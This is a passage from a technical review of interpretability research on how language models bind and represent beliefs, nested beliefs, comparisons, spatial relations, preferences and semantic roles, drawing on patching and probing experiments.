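This is the same pattern as the two sets of sales, with believers in place of sellers, so a model cannot use pairs alone to determine what Bob believes about the bottle. It has to use Bob and the bottle together as keys.

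Beliefs can also raise a problem of order. In *Truth and Falsehood*, a chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Bertrand Russell uses the example of Othello's false belief that Desdemona loves Cassio. This cannot be a relation between Othello and Desdemona's love for Cassio, since there is no such love. Russell therefore analysed it as a relation between Othello, Desdemona, loving and Cassio. But the belief that Cassio loves Desdemona would relate the same four things. Russell answered that believing puts its objects in an order. He later gave up this answer because, as Griffin explains in *Wittgenstein's criticism of Russell's theory of judgment* (1985), Othello's belief cannot rearrange the real Desdemona and Cassio. In a 1913 manuscript, Russell instead specified which position Desdemona and Cassio each occupy in the loving, which is close to giving each a role.

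Bob's belief about the bottle avoids this problem, because beer cannot contain a bottle. If every belief in a text is about what something contains, containing does not need to be an argument, so only three arguments remain, which are the believer, the object and the state.

### Two characters and two containers

Prakash and colleagues wrote a set of stories called CausalToM to find out how models keep track of such beliefs. ("ToM" stands for theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think.) In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The prompt tells the model that characters have beliefs only about containers they filled themselves or saw someone fill, and that otherwise the answer is "unknown". If neither character sees what the other does, the four possible questions have these answers:

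| | What is in the bottle? | What is in the cup? |
|---|---|---|
| According to Bob | beer | unknown |
| According to Carla | unknown | coffee |

Only three of the 15 models tested answered more than 80 per cent of the questions correctly both with and without statements about who can see whom. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the model studied most closely, scored 95 per cent without such statements and 92 per cent with them. Each experiment used 80 cases that the model had answered correctly, so the results describe only how it reaches correct answers.

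### The lookback mechanism

Prakash and colleagues found that the model repeatedly uses a procedure they call a *lookback*. The model copies a piece of information to two places. One copy, the *address*, goes to an earlier token, alongside the *payload*, which is information the model may need later. The other copy, the *pointer*, goes to a later token. An attention head there turns the pointer into a query and the address into a key. Because the two match, the head attends to the earlier token and copies the payload to the later one.

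This suits a model that reads a story before it sees the question. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* reached a similar conclusion using texts about objects in boxes. The models gathered the relevant information once the question became clear, rather than keeping an up-to-date record of the boxes' contents as they read.

The information copied in the belief stories consists of ordering IDs. For the question "What does Carla believe the cup contains?", the steps are:

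1. Carla is the second character, the cup the second object and coffee the second state. Each token's vector includes its ordering ID.
2. Attention copies the IDs of Carla and the cup to the token "coffee". They form the address (second character, second object). The payload next to it is coffee's own ID, "second state".
3. The names "Carla" and "cup" in the question supply the same two IDs as a pointer, which reaches the last token of the prompt.
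4. In the *binding lookback*, the pointer matches the address at "coffee", and the last token receives the payload, "second state".
5. In the *answer lookback*, "second state" becomes the pointer. It matches the ID at "coffee", and this time the payload is the word itself.

Patching each layer in turn showed where the information is in Llama-3-70B-Instruct:

| Layers | Token | Information |
|---|---|---|
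| 20–34 | Characters and objects in the story | Their ordering IDs |
| 33–38 | States, such as "coffee" | The address and the state's own ID |
| 34–52 | Last token | The ID of the state that answers the question |
| 52–56 | Last token | The answer lookback replaces this ID with the word |

The clearest evidence comes from the last token. Prakash and colleagues paired the story above with one that mentions Carla and her cup first and uses different drinks. In this second story, the answer about Carla's cup is "tea", the first drink. They copied the last token's vector from the second story into the first, where the model normally answers "coffee". When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the vector contained the finished answer. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories but is the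 first drink in the story that received the patch. The vector at those layers must therefore have carried the drink's order number rather than the word itself.

Another experiment tested the address. The researchers swapped the order of the story's two sentences without changing any words. They then replaced the vector for "beer" as first drink with the one for "beer" as second drink, and the vector for "coffee" as second drink with the one for "coffee" as first drink. When asked about Carla's cup, the model now answered "beer", most reliably when they made the replacement in layers 33 to 38.

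Swapping the IDs at the characters' and objects' own tokens had little effect. The hypothesis predicts this, because the pointer and the address change together and still match. When the researchers also held the drinks' vectors fixed, so that only the pointer changed, the answer flipped. These two results are hard to explain without two copies of the same information that have to match.

### Whether the triple is bound

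In the experiments so far, the character's ID and the object's ID moved together. They also always match in the stories, because the first character fills the first object with the first state. A single number for each event could therefore replace all three IDs.

In their appendices, Prakash and colleagues changed the two IDs separately, using questions whose answer is "unknown", such as what Bob believes the cup contains. The pointer for this question is (first character, second object), which matches neither address. When they changed only the character's ID, the pointer became (second character, second object) and the model answered with the second drink. When they changed only the object's ID, the model also answered with a drink instead of "unknown". Both results held whether they changed the IDs in the story, with the addresses held fixed, or in the question. The model therefore uses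 both the character and the object, and a researcher can edit one without the other.

Prakash and colleagues describe this as a search for an address with two parts, but a simpler procedure would give the same results. The model could look up the event numbers of the character and the object. If the numbers match, it returns the drink with that number, and if not, it answers "unknown". This procedure also uses both the character and the object, but only to check that they belong to the same event.

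The two procedures give different answers when one character has beliefs about several objects. Beliefs A need four addresses, (first, first), (first, second), (second, first) and (second, second). A search by two-part address can handle all four, while the simpler procedure would answer "unknown" to half of the questions. In the stories where neither character sees the other, only (first, first) and (second, second) occur. Prakash and colleagues also found the mechanism in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with three characters, three objects and three states, but the larger stories add only (third, third).

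Two characters in CausalToM also never hold conflicting beliefs about the same container. Someone fills each container once, and the other character either knows what is in it or has no belief about it. So the believer determines whether the model answers with a drink or "unknown", but never which of two drinks it names. The experiments are strong evidence that models look up beliefs through order numbers and check the character against the object. But the experiments don't show that the believer and the object together can select a state, which Beliefs A and B require.

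Experiments on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct also supported the mechanism, although the researchers exchanged only whole vectors in these models, not subspaces. They also tested Llama-3-70B-Instruct on BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories that includes false beliefs. The last token again seemed to carry the state's ID in layers 33 to 51 and the answer after layer 59. But BigToM stories are harder to alter without making them incoherent, so the researchers could repeat only some of the experiments. The subspaces also differed considerably between the two sets of stories, so an edit fitted to one set might fail on the other even though the mechanism's steps are the same.

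### When one character watches another

Some CausalToM stories add that Bob can observe Carla's actions but Carla cannot observe Bob's. Bob then knows what is in both containers. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model handles this with a third lookback, the *visibility lookback*. In their account, the model creates an ID for the sentence about who can see whom, keeps one copy at that sentence as an address, and passes another to later tokens as a pointer.

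To test this, they took a story in which the queried character could not see the other and patched in activations from one in which the character could. A successful patch should change the answer from "unknown" to a drink. Patching the visibility sentence worked in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. Between these ranges neither patch worked alone, but patching both sets of tokens together worked from layer 10 onwards. A lookback in layers 24 to 31 would produce this pattern, because patching only one end leaves a pointer and an address that don't match.

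It is less clear what information the lookback brings forward. Prakash and colleagues suspect that it is the ordering ID of the observed character, which the model could then use to find what that character did. Consistent with this, stopping the visibility sentence from attending to earlier sentences impaired the answers. But with two characters, Bob could only be watching one person, so a signal indicating only that Bob can see someone would also be enough. Stories with three characters would distinguish the two explanations, but none of the three models consistently answered the visibility questions correctly for such stories.

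### A slot for the value and a selector for the context

A belief can also conflict with reality, so a text can give one object two states. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) used texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The cup alone no longer determines the colour, so the model's answer must also depend on whether the question is about Anna's belief or reality.

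They looked for the relevant subspaces with *distributed alignment search*, which leaves the model unchanged and trains a small set of directions so that swapping activations along them between two runs changes the answer in a specified way. They trained a subspace at the colour token to control answers about the belief. It also controlled answers about reality, with 87 to 95 per cent of its original effect in Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B. They call it a *value slot* because it holds the colour without marking it as believed or real. A linear probe on the same tokens perfectly distinguished believed colours from real ones in the one model where they tried it, so the activations contain this distinction outside the slot.

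The colour the model reports depends on a second subspace, at the last token of the question. Steele and colleagues call it a *router*, and it selects the context. To test it, they replaced this part of the vector with the same part from a text about a different object in a different colour. In every case, a router from a text about a belief made the model report what Anna believed about the cup, and one from a text about reality made it report the cup's real colour. The router therefore doesn't carry a colour, since the model would then have answered with the colour from the other text. The belief and reality routers are also largely separate, since using one in place of the other produced at most 28 per cent of the effect in any model.

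Exchanging a subspace found by training could have the intended effect even if the model does not normally use that subspace. Steele and colleagues therefore removed the selectors from ordinary runs. In OLMo-2, accuracy fell from 96 per cent to zero on questions about the belief and from 100 to 2 per cent on questions about reality. Removing random subspaces of the same size made almost no difference. One control failed in the Qwen models, where adding a belief selector to a question that was already about the belief disrupted some of the answers.

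The models seem to use the same slot for beliefs they have to infer. In one set of texts, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. Changing whom Carol sees changed the belief Qwen2.5-7B attributed to her in 99 per cent of cases. In the three base models tested, a subspace trained on stated beliefs steered these inferred beliefs with 74 to 97 per cent of its effect on stated beliefs. A subspace trained on inferred beliefs steered stated beliefs about as well.

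In Prakash and colleagues' account of lookbacks, the believer is part of the address at the state's token, whereas the value slot contains no label for the believer. Steele and colleagues think the router may be similar to the pointer in a lookback, but they edited the residual stream, and a direct comparison would require editing the queries and keys.

### Beliefs, pictures and memories

In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) asked whether models treat belief differently from other contexts in which objects can differ from reality. A flower that is red in reality can be purple in a portrait, in someone's memory or in a hypothetical. Formal semantics, which studies meaning using logic, analyses these contexts differently because they license different inferences. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier instead saw them all as *mental spaces*. Speakers open a space with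 a phrase such as "Alice believes" or "in the painting" and give it its own facts about objects it shares with other spaces.

The experiments covered nine kinds of context in Qwen2.5-3B, Pythia-2.8b and Falcon3-3B. Each text gave an object one colour in reality and another in the alternative context. Exchanging a subspace of at most four dimensions was enough to switch the answer to the alternative colour every time. But exchanging a single random direction also did so in 58 per cent of Qwen's cases, so only the difference between these figures counts as evidence.

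Selectors also worked in kinds of context they were not trained on. For example, a selector trained on hypotheticals redirected questions about beliefs and about yesterday. On average, selectors switched the answer in other kinds of context about 80 to 90 per cent of the time, compared with 28 to 38 per cent for random subspaces of the same size. On a scale where 0 is the random result and 1 is the selector's success in its own context, Pythia scored 0.89, Qwen 0.73 and Falcon3 0.71. Steele and colleagues had set a threshold of 0.7 in advance, which Qwen and Falcon3 only just passed. Selectors trained on paintings transferred less well than the others.

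A switch between "real" and "not real" could explain these results more simply than a selector that identifies each context. Every text in the transfer experiments gives the object just two colours, one real and one not, so such a switch would transfer from hypotheticals to beliefs even if it could not distinguish a belief from a painting. Steele and colleagues say it is still open whether two non-actual contexts have separate selectors in general.

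Some of their other experiments suggest that a selector can be more specific. When a text says what Alice believes now and what she used to believe, the selector for each belief has no effect on questions about the other, although both beliefs use the same value slot. The same holds for a painting of a photograph. So models can select between two non-actual contexts when a text contains both. The important case for belief as a three-place relation is two people who disagree about the same cup. If Anna's selector has no effect on questions about Ben, and works for what Anna believes about other objects, then the believer is a key that the model can combine with an object.

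A further experiment separated the value a model reports from the value it uses in an inference. A rule in the prompt assigned blue and green things to Anna, and red and brown things to Ben. Qwen could both name an object's colour and say who should get it. Steele and colleagues trained one subspace to change each answer:

| Subspace trained to change | Reported colour changed | Recipient changed |
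|---|---|---|
| Colour, in Qwen2.5-3B | 100% | 0% |
| Recipient, in Qwen2.5-3B | 32% | 100% |
| Colour, in Falcon3-3B | 100% | 49% |
| Recipient, in Falcon3-3B | 29% | 100% |

An edit can therefore change Qwen's answer about a blue cup's color to red while Qwen still assigns the cup to Anna. If beliefs work the same way, changing a model's answer about what Bob believes might not change its prediction of what he will do. But the experiment used a single rule and no conflicting beliefs, and Pythia could not apply the rule.

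The layer of the edits also matters. In Qwen the edits were in layer 34 of 36, where the model may already have computed the recipient. The second subspace might then carry the name "Anna" or "Ben" instead of the colour that the rule uses. In Falcon3 the edits were in layer 13 of 22, and the colour edit changed the recipient about half the time. This would make sense if the two answers still share a source in the middle layers. Repeating the experiment at several layers of the same model would test this.

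Models can also confuse a belief with reality when they learned the facts in training rather than from the text. *Mechanist* (2026), which uses an AI system to search for mechanisms inside models, gives the example of the 2026 World Cup final. After reading that James believes the match is in Los Angeles, a model may say that it really is there, or that James believes it is in New Jersey, the true location. In the Pythia and OLMo models, different attention heads support reporting the belief and reporting the fact, and disabling either set of heads impaired the corresponding ability. Here too, belief and reality depend on partly separate components, which can interfere with each other.

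### Beliefs about beliefs

"Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is blue" has four arguments, including two believers, Anna and Ben. Their order matters, because Ben may not think that Anna thinks the cup is blue. This is Russell's problem again, and the two people can easily swap places, unlike beer and bottles.

Steele and colleagues have early results on nested beliefs. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a subspace trained on simple beliefs also controlled the colour in nested ones, with 90 per cent of its original effect. In the base version of Qwen2.5-14B, the nested belief had its own selector, which did not affect answers to questions about the simple belief. The slot may therefore be the same at every depth while the selector differs, but the evidence for each part of this finding comes from a single model.

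Longer chains are much harder. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines questions such as "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" If all four watched the cake move and saw one another watching, a model can ignore the chain and just say where the cake is. The paper therefore counts how many different events are needed to work out what Amy thinks, what Amy thinks Ben thinks, and so on. In an earlier benchmark, Hi-ToM, only three of the 120 questions with four believers needed four different events.

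They wrote new stories in which every added believer requires another event. The models had to answer directly, without reasoning first:

| Believers in the question | GPT-6 Sol | Average of four models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.0% | 73.5% |
| 2 | 62.0% | 44.6% |
| 3 | 58.5% | 43.6% |
| 4 | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| 5 | 36.0% | 21.9% |

When the models could reason before answering, they averaged about 60 per cent on questions with four believers and 58 per cent on those with five. Human participants who could not reread the stories correctly answered about 9 per cent of the questions with four or five believers.

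With four believers, 75 per cent of the wrong answers from Gemma 4 31B and half of those from Qwen3-32B were correct answers for a shorter chain, such as what Amy thinks Ben thinks. To trace these answers, You and colleagues blocked the models' attention to particular paragraphs. When a model was right, blocking the paragraph with the event that determines the answer to the full question made the correct answer more than 100,000 times less likely. When a model had given the answer for a shorter chain, blocking the paragraph for that chain usually had the largest effect, and blocking the one for the full question had little effect. In these errors, the models had thus retrieved a real belief from the story but attached it to the wrong chain of believers.

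Patching also showed that information about each person moves to the last token directly from that person's name, not through the other names in the chain. The last token must then combine the names in the right order. Suppose Amy secretly watches Carol see the cake being moved. We then know where Amy thinks Carol thinks the cake is, but not where Carol thinks Amy thinks it is. Since a plain sum has no order, the information from each name must also indicate its place in the chain. One could test this by swapping only the information about two names' places in the activations. If the model represents the order separately from the people, then when asked where Amy thinks Carol thinks the cake is, it should instead answer where Carol thinks Amy thinks it is.

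## Comparisons stored as facts or computed from quantities

A model can make many comparisons without a record of them. If a text gives A's weight as 5 kg and B's as 8 kg, the model can answer that B is heavier even though no sentence compares them. By contrast, it needs a record of what Amy saw to say where she thinks the cake is.

"B is heavier than A" has two arguments. "B is heavier than A by 3 kg" has three, because the amount is also an argument. "B is between A and C in weight" has three as well, as does "Ana prefers tea to coffee", which relates a person and two drinks. The first three statements can be worked out from the objects' weights, but Ana's preference would require something like her rating of each drink.

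### One edit to three weights

Suppose A weighs 5 kg, B 8 kg and C 12 kg. A model could *store* each comparison as a fact, which requires recording which item is heavier. If several comparisons share items, the model would also have to record which items belong to the same comparison, for example with an event index. Alternatively, it could store only the three weights and *compute* a comparison when a question requires one. In the simplest version, the position of an item $x$ along one direction represents its weight, and a linear probe could read that position as a number $q(x)$. The sign of $q(B) - q(A)$ shows which of the two items is heavier, and its size shows by how much. B is in the middle if $q(B) - q(A)$ and $q(C) - q(B)$ have the same sign.

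Suppose a researcher changes A's weight to 10 kg, or instead reverses the single stored fact that B is heavier than A:

| Question | Before | A's weight changed to 10 kg | One stored fact reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is A or B heavier? | B | A | A |
| By how much? | 3 kg | 2 kg | 3 kg |
| Is A or C heavier? | C | C | C |
| By how much? | 7 kg | 2 kg | 7 kg |
| Which one is in the middle? | B | A | B |

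Changing the weight changes every answer that depends on it, and the new answers are consistent with each other. Reversing one fact doesn't change the others, so the answers in the last column are inconsistent, with A and C both heavier than B but B in the middle.

*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports that when typical editing methods were applied to facts that models had learned in training, they updated about 63 per cent of the related facts that should have changed and disturbed about 65 per cent of those that should have stayed the same. If several answers change after an edit, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model uses a scale. The new answers also have to match what the new weight implies.

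Betweenness is also harder to compute than a plain comparison. If B weighs 8 kg, it is in the middle when A weighs 5 kg and C 12 kg, and when A weighs 10 kg and C 6 kg. It is not in the middle when A weighs 10 kg and C 12 kg, or when A weighs 5 kg and C 6 kg. As with the linear decoder for the sales, no score that only adds a contribution from each item can separate these cases. A model needs a non-linear step, such as checking whether two comparisons agree.

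### Quantities learned in training

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, tested GPT-2 small on sentences about a war that lasted from the year 1732 to the year "17", which the model should complete with a number above 32. They isolated a circuit, a small part of the network that produces the answer, and found that the feed-forward steps in the last layers make years after the start year more likely. The prompt doesn't state a comparison that the model could retrieve.

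For real people and places, the quantity does not have to be in the prompt. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, trained linear probes that predict a place's latitude and longitude from Llama 2's activations at its name. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, found small subspaces that track properties such as birth years. They call a representation *monotonic* if values consistently rise or consistently fall along a direction. A monotonic representation of birth years is enough to decide who is older, or whose age falls between two others'. Deciding whether someone is older by three years also requires equal steps along the direction to stand for equal numbers of years.

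In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) studied whether models use these directions when they compare. They wrote 5,000 questions each about births, deaths and latitudes, such as whether Cristiano was born before Messi, using only people and places whose numbers Llama-3-8B-Instruct had given correctly. With the best prompts, the model answered about 75 per cent of the birth and death questions correctly, but only 56 per cent of the latitude questions. A regression with five directions predicted the numbers from the vectors at the names, with an R-squared above 0.8.

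They then added a multiple of the first of these directions to the vector at the second name. This flipped clearly more answers than adding a random direction did for births and deaths, but the gap was smaller for latitude. The effect disappeared about halfway through the layers. Results for birth years in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B were similar.

This is decent evidence that the models compare people using something like a birth year, but the measure is crude because it counts every flipped answer, regardless of direction. Moving Messi's birth to a later year should turn some answers from "no" to "yes" and none from "yes" to "no". Each prompt also contains only one comparison, so the experiment cannot show whether an edited year carries over to other comparisons, as in the table of weights.

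A small transformer can learn this two-step procedure. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), a model trained from scratch to compare entities retrieved both values in parallel at the entities' tokens in its lower layers, then produced the result in later layers. Large pretrained models follow the procedure less consistently. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) asked models questions such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer, and the answers often contradicted the models' own figures. Models favoured entities that were popular, appeared in a particular position in the question or often co-occurred with words in the question. For models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, these cues predicted the choices better than the models' own figures did. Models with 32 billion parameters relied more on their figures when these were reliable, and step-by-step reasoning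 increased this reliance in models of all sizes.

### Lengths and weights with units

When a text states the quantities, a model could convert them to a common scale and then compare. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, tested this with questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. The answer depends on the sign of

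$$\log r_1 - \log r_2 + \log s_1 - \log s_2$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the numbers and $s_1$ and $s_2$ the sizes of the units. All seven models made most of their errors when this total was close to zero. That happens when the larger number comes with the smaller unit and the two differences nearly cancel.

For such close cases with metric lengths, Sasaki and colleagues predicted how strongly Qwen3-4B would favour one answer. Two cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 76 per cent of the variation. The two lengths converted to a common scale explained only 3.5 per cent, and the exact sizes of the number and unit differences explained 6 per cent, so the model seems to rely on rough cues. Swapping subspaces trained to carry the number and unit differences also steered the answers better than swapping subspaces for the two converted lengths.

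With the three weights, a model might represent the difference between A and B instead of A's weight. Editing that difference would change A's comparison with B but not with C, just as if the comparison were a stored fact. So a model can compute its comparisons and still not show the coordinated changes in the table.

### Orders without numbers

A text can also give an order without quantities, as in "A is lighter than B. B is lighter than C." The text doesn't compare A and C directly, so the order-of-mention codes that Zhou found are not enough on their own to answer a question about them. The model has to chain the two facts or turn them into positions on a scale.

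A model that compares quantities on a noisy scale should make fewer errors when the items are far apart, whereas a model that chains stored comparisons should make more, because each extra step can introduce an error.

A model trained on stated comparisons can learn to represent the items on a scale. Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, trained one-layer transformers only on neighbouring pairs from a hidden order. The models learned to compare distant pairs too, and were more confident the further apart the items were. With 15 items, an item's position along the main axis of the vectors had a correlation of 0.96 with its rank. This structure faded with further training. Singh did not test whether editing it would change the models' answers.

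The best evidence on orders that appear only in the prompt comes from Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*. They asked language models about familiar orders, such as countries by population, without giving any comparisons. They also tested new orders of eleven people by height, described in ten sentences that each compared two people next to each other in the order. In 15 of 18 models, accuracy rose with the distance between two items in the familiar orders and fell with it in the new ones. When the models could reason first, 18 of 19 needed more reasoning for distant pairs in the new orders. Accuracy followed the same pattern in forty human participants.

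In Qwen3-32B, Russin and colleagues removed the direction that encodes how US states rank by population. The model got worse at comparing states from memory, but not at reasoning from comparisons in the prompt. Disabling the 32 of its 4,096 attention heads that attended most to the relevant comparisons during reasoning made it worse at reasoning from the prompt, but not at comparing from memory. The model thus uses a scale for familiar orders and chains facts for new ones. Since the removed direction came from a familiar order, the model could still have a separate scale for new orders. The main evidence against this is that accuracy falls with distance.

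The two strategies can also conflict. When the prompt stated the opposite of the real order, models often answered according to the real order unless they reasoned first. A researcher who reads only the scale would find the order learned in training, regardless of the prompt.

### Objects in space

Spatial relations such as "above" could likewise follow from positions. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) used sentences such as "The cup is above the table", with 61 objects and six relations. Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly from the activations of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Within a small subspace, the vector for a diagonal relation such as "above and to the right" was nearly parallel to the sum of the vectors for its parts, with an average cosine of 0.99, but the average was only 0.40 in the full activation space.

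They then added the direction for one relation at the last token of the prompt and asked the model where the object was. The model gave the intended answer in 446 of 600 cases:

| Relation added | Successes out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Above, below, left (each) | 100 |
| Right | 79 |
| In front | 62 |
| Behind | 5 |

An edit at the last token can change which relation word the model produces without changing any object's represented position. If the activations stored a position for the cup, editing that position should change the cup's relation to every other object in the text. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) also decoded spatial layouts and steered answers, most strongly in the middle layers, but steering towards the correct answer could likewise change the answer without changing any represented position.

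These experiments don't test how models represent betweenness or comparisons with an amount. A direct test of betweenness would be to move the cup past a book and ask the model which of three objects is now in the middle. For comparisons with an amount, it would be to edit an item's weight and ask how much heavier one item now is than another.

### Who prefers what

Suppose Ana prefers tea to coffee and Ben prefers coffee to tea. A single scale for how good each drink is cannot represent both preferences. Adding a number for each person does not help, because it raises or lowers both drinks equally and leaves their order unchanged. A model must either use a separate scale for each person or store the preferences as facts. Stored facts can also represent circular preferences, which no scale can, such as a text in which Ana prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea.

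Most research on preferences in activations concerns the model's own choices, which look like comparisons of quantities. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks, fitted a score to each task, and trained a linear probe to predict the scores. For new tasks, the predictions correlated with the fitted scores at 0.87. Adding the probe's direction to one task's tokens and subtracting it from the other's raised the chance of choosing the first task to about 99 per cent, and doing the opposite lowered it to about 1 per cent.

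The scores also depend on the character the model is playing. When the model was prompted to play an evil persona, the same probe gave harmful tasks higher scores than harmless ones. So the preferences belong to the persona, but the model plays only one persona at a time and does not have to represent two people's preferences separately.

Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, applied a common scale to conflicts between ten values, such as honesty and privacy. If the priority between two values is the difference between their positions on the scale, priorities add across pairs, so one pair's priority can be predicted from the others. For pairs left out of the fitting data, predictions of which value a response would favour scored an average of between 0.69 and 0.81 in five models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But when they fitted the scale to only ten pairs, just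 one of which compared privacy with another protective value or with autonomy, it put honesty and fairness on the wrong side of privacy.

It is less clear whether a model ties an evaluation to a particular person. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), researchers steered how good or bad certain visits seemed, some made by the model and some by a character called Maya. Steering Maya's visits changed the model's own choice about as much as steering its own visits, with ratios of 1.08, 1.01 and 0.99 in three models. In another set-up, steering the model's own visits had a somewhat larger effect. The model may not track whose experience it was, or it may treat Maya's good visit as a reason to go there itself.

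None of these studies tests a preference that a text attributes to someone else, such as the three-place relation "Ana prefers tea to coffee." One could start with a text in which Ana and Ben both rank tea above coffee and coffee above juice, then edit the activations so that Ana prefers juice to tea. If the model has a scale for each person, it should now also answer that Ana prefers juice to coffee, while its answers about Ben stay the same. If it stores each preference as a fact, it should still answer that Ana prefers coffee to juice.

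## Roles a probe can read and roles the model uses

Before researchers can edit who prefers what, they have to find that information in the activations, and they usually start with a probe. Suppose a probe correctly identifies Ana as the seller. This could support any of three claims:

- *Decoding.* The activations contain enough information to work out the role, at least for texts like the ones used to train the probe.
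- *Transfer.* The probe also works on new words and new constructions.
- *Use.* The model relies on this information when it answers questions about the sale.

A probe that decodes roles in its training texts may not transfer to new people or constructions. If the training texts contain only two people and four constructions, there are just eight kinds of sentence, and a probe with thousands of weights can learn a label for each. Even a probe that transfers might be reading a copy of the information that later layers do not use.

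### Giving in twelve constructions

Denning and colleagues first compared sentence vectors without training a probe. They compared each of 94 sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", with its passive version and with a sentence that reverses the roles, "The author saved the lawyer". In all four models (BERT, GPT-2 small, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B), the sentence with reversed roles had the more similar vector. The 117 people who rated such pairs judged the passive version to be more similar. Sentence structure thus affected the models' vectors more than roles did.

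A role can have a small effect on a vector and still be readable from it. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) used sentences with three roles, such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake". They compared each sentence's vector with the vectors for two formal descriptions that label the agent, recipient and thing sold, one correct and one with the two names swapped. In most of the models they tested, the sentence was closer to the correct description. This held even when they shuffled the parts of the description, so the order of the names does not explain the result.

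They also looked at the token just before a name. After they corrected for a general preference for "agent", the vector there in Llama-3 favoured the word "agent", "recipient" or "theme" (the thing given or sold) according to the role of the coming name. The model has not processed the name at that point, so the result shows that it predicts a recipient, for example, but not that it has bound Evelyn to that role. They did not test whether changing this information changes the model's answers.

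Denning and colleagues' second experiment used a three-place relation throughout. A typical sentence was "The man gave the woman the milk", which they rewrote in 12 constructions. These could be active or passive, use "gave the woman the milk" or "gave the milk to the woman", and emphasise one participant, as in "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". Each construction had two versions, one with the man as giver and one with the woman as giver. With 50 sets of words, this made 1,200 sentences. Because the constructions vary, no single cue, such as the first noun or the word "by", identifies the giver in all of them.

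They then trained linear classifiers to decide whether two sentences from the same set had the same giver, using the difference between the sentences' vectors as input. They trained each classifier on ten constructions and tested it on pairs made from the other two, repeating this for all 66 ways to leave out two constructions.

Most layers scored below 0.60, where chance is 0.50. The best result came from layer 5 of GPT-2, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.594 to 0.667, but accuracy ranged from 0.32 to 0.995 depending on which constructions were left out, and about a third of the tests were at chance or below. For comparison, when the constructions differed in one or two respects, about 70 per cent of the human participants rated sentences with the same giver as more similar than sentences with different givers.

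The task itself may have kept these scores down. Suppose that a sentence's vector contains $+r$ if the man is the giver and $-r$ if the woman is. A linear probe could then read the giver from any single sentence. But the difference between two sentences is

$$0 \text{ for the same giver}, \qquad +2r \text{ or } -2r \text{ for different givers,}$$

depending on which sentence comes first. A linear classifier has only one boundary, so it cannot put 0 on one side and both $+2r$ and $-2r$ on the other. If the order within pairs were random, it could be right at most 75 per cent of the time. Some of the scores were higher than this, which suggests that the order was not random. Even so, a low score on this task is weaker evidence that role information is missing than a low score from a probe on single sentences.

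Attention heads did better, though Denning and colleagues could test them only in BERT, a 2018 model in which tokens can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. For each head, they collected ten attention weights between the main words of a sentence and trained the same kind of classifier on pairs of sentences. Head 5 in layer 11 reached an accuracy of 0.79, which barely depended on how much the two constructions differed. In most of the constructions, the verb and the thing given both attended more to the giver than to the recipient in this head, and the recipient attended more to the giver than the giver did to the recipient.

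A head can distinguish giver from recipient even though the sentence vectors barely do. The head multiplies a query from one word by a key from another, which a linear classifier that reads one vector for the whole sentence cannot do. The result also fits McCoy and colleagues' finding that the vector at the full stop mainly records word order.

The experiment is evidence that roles can be decoded from one head in an old model, and that the decoding transfers to new constructions. It does not test transfer to new words, because the training and test sentences used the same 50 sets of words. Denning and colleagues left whether the model uses these roles to future work. All four models date from 2023 or earlier, and the study deliberately used models trained only to predict words. Although giving has three arguments, only the giver and recipient swapped roles. The milk was always the thing given,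 so a model could recognise its role without any binding.

### The Jacobian lens and J-space

Dawlah and colleagues tested newer models and also tried to establish whether the models use the roles. They asked whether roles are present in the part of the residual stream that a method called the Jacobian lens can turn into words.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced this lens. It measures how a small change to an activation affects the words that the model will produce. For each layer $\ell$, they computed the Jacobian, the table of responses on which Hernandez and colleagues based their decoders, from that layer to the last one. They averaged it over 1,000 prompts, all tokens $t$ and all later tokens $t'$ (including $t$ itself):

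$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The Jacobian lens links an activation to the model's whole vocabulary rather than to the object of one relation. The matrix $W_U$ turns the last layer's vector into a score for every vocabulary token, and each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a direction for one token. Moving an activation along that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce the token now or later. The lens ranks all tokens by how strongly the activation points in their directions.

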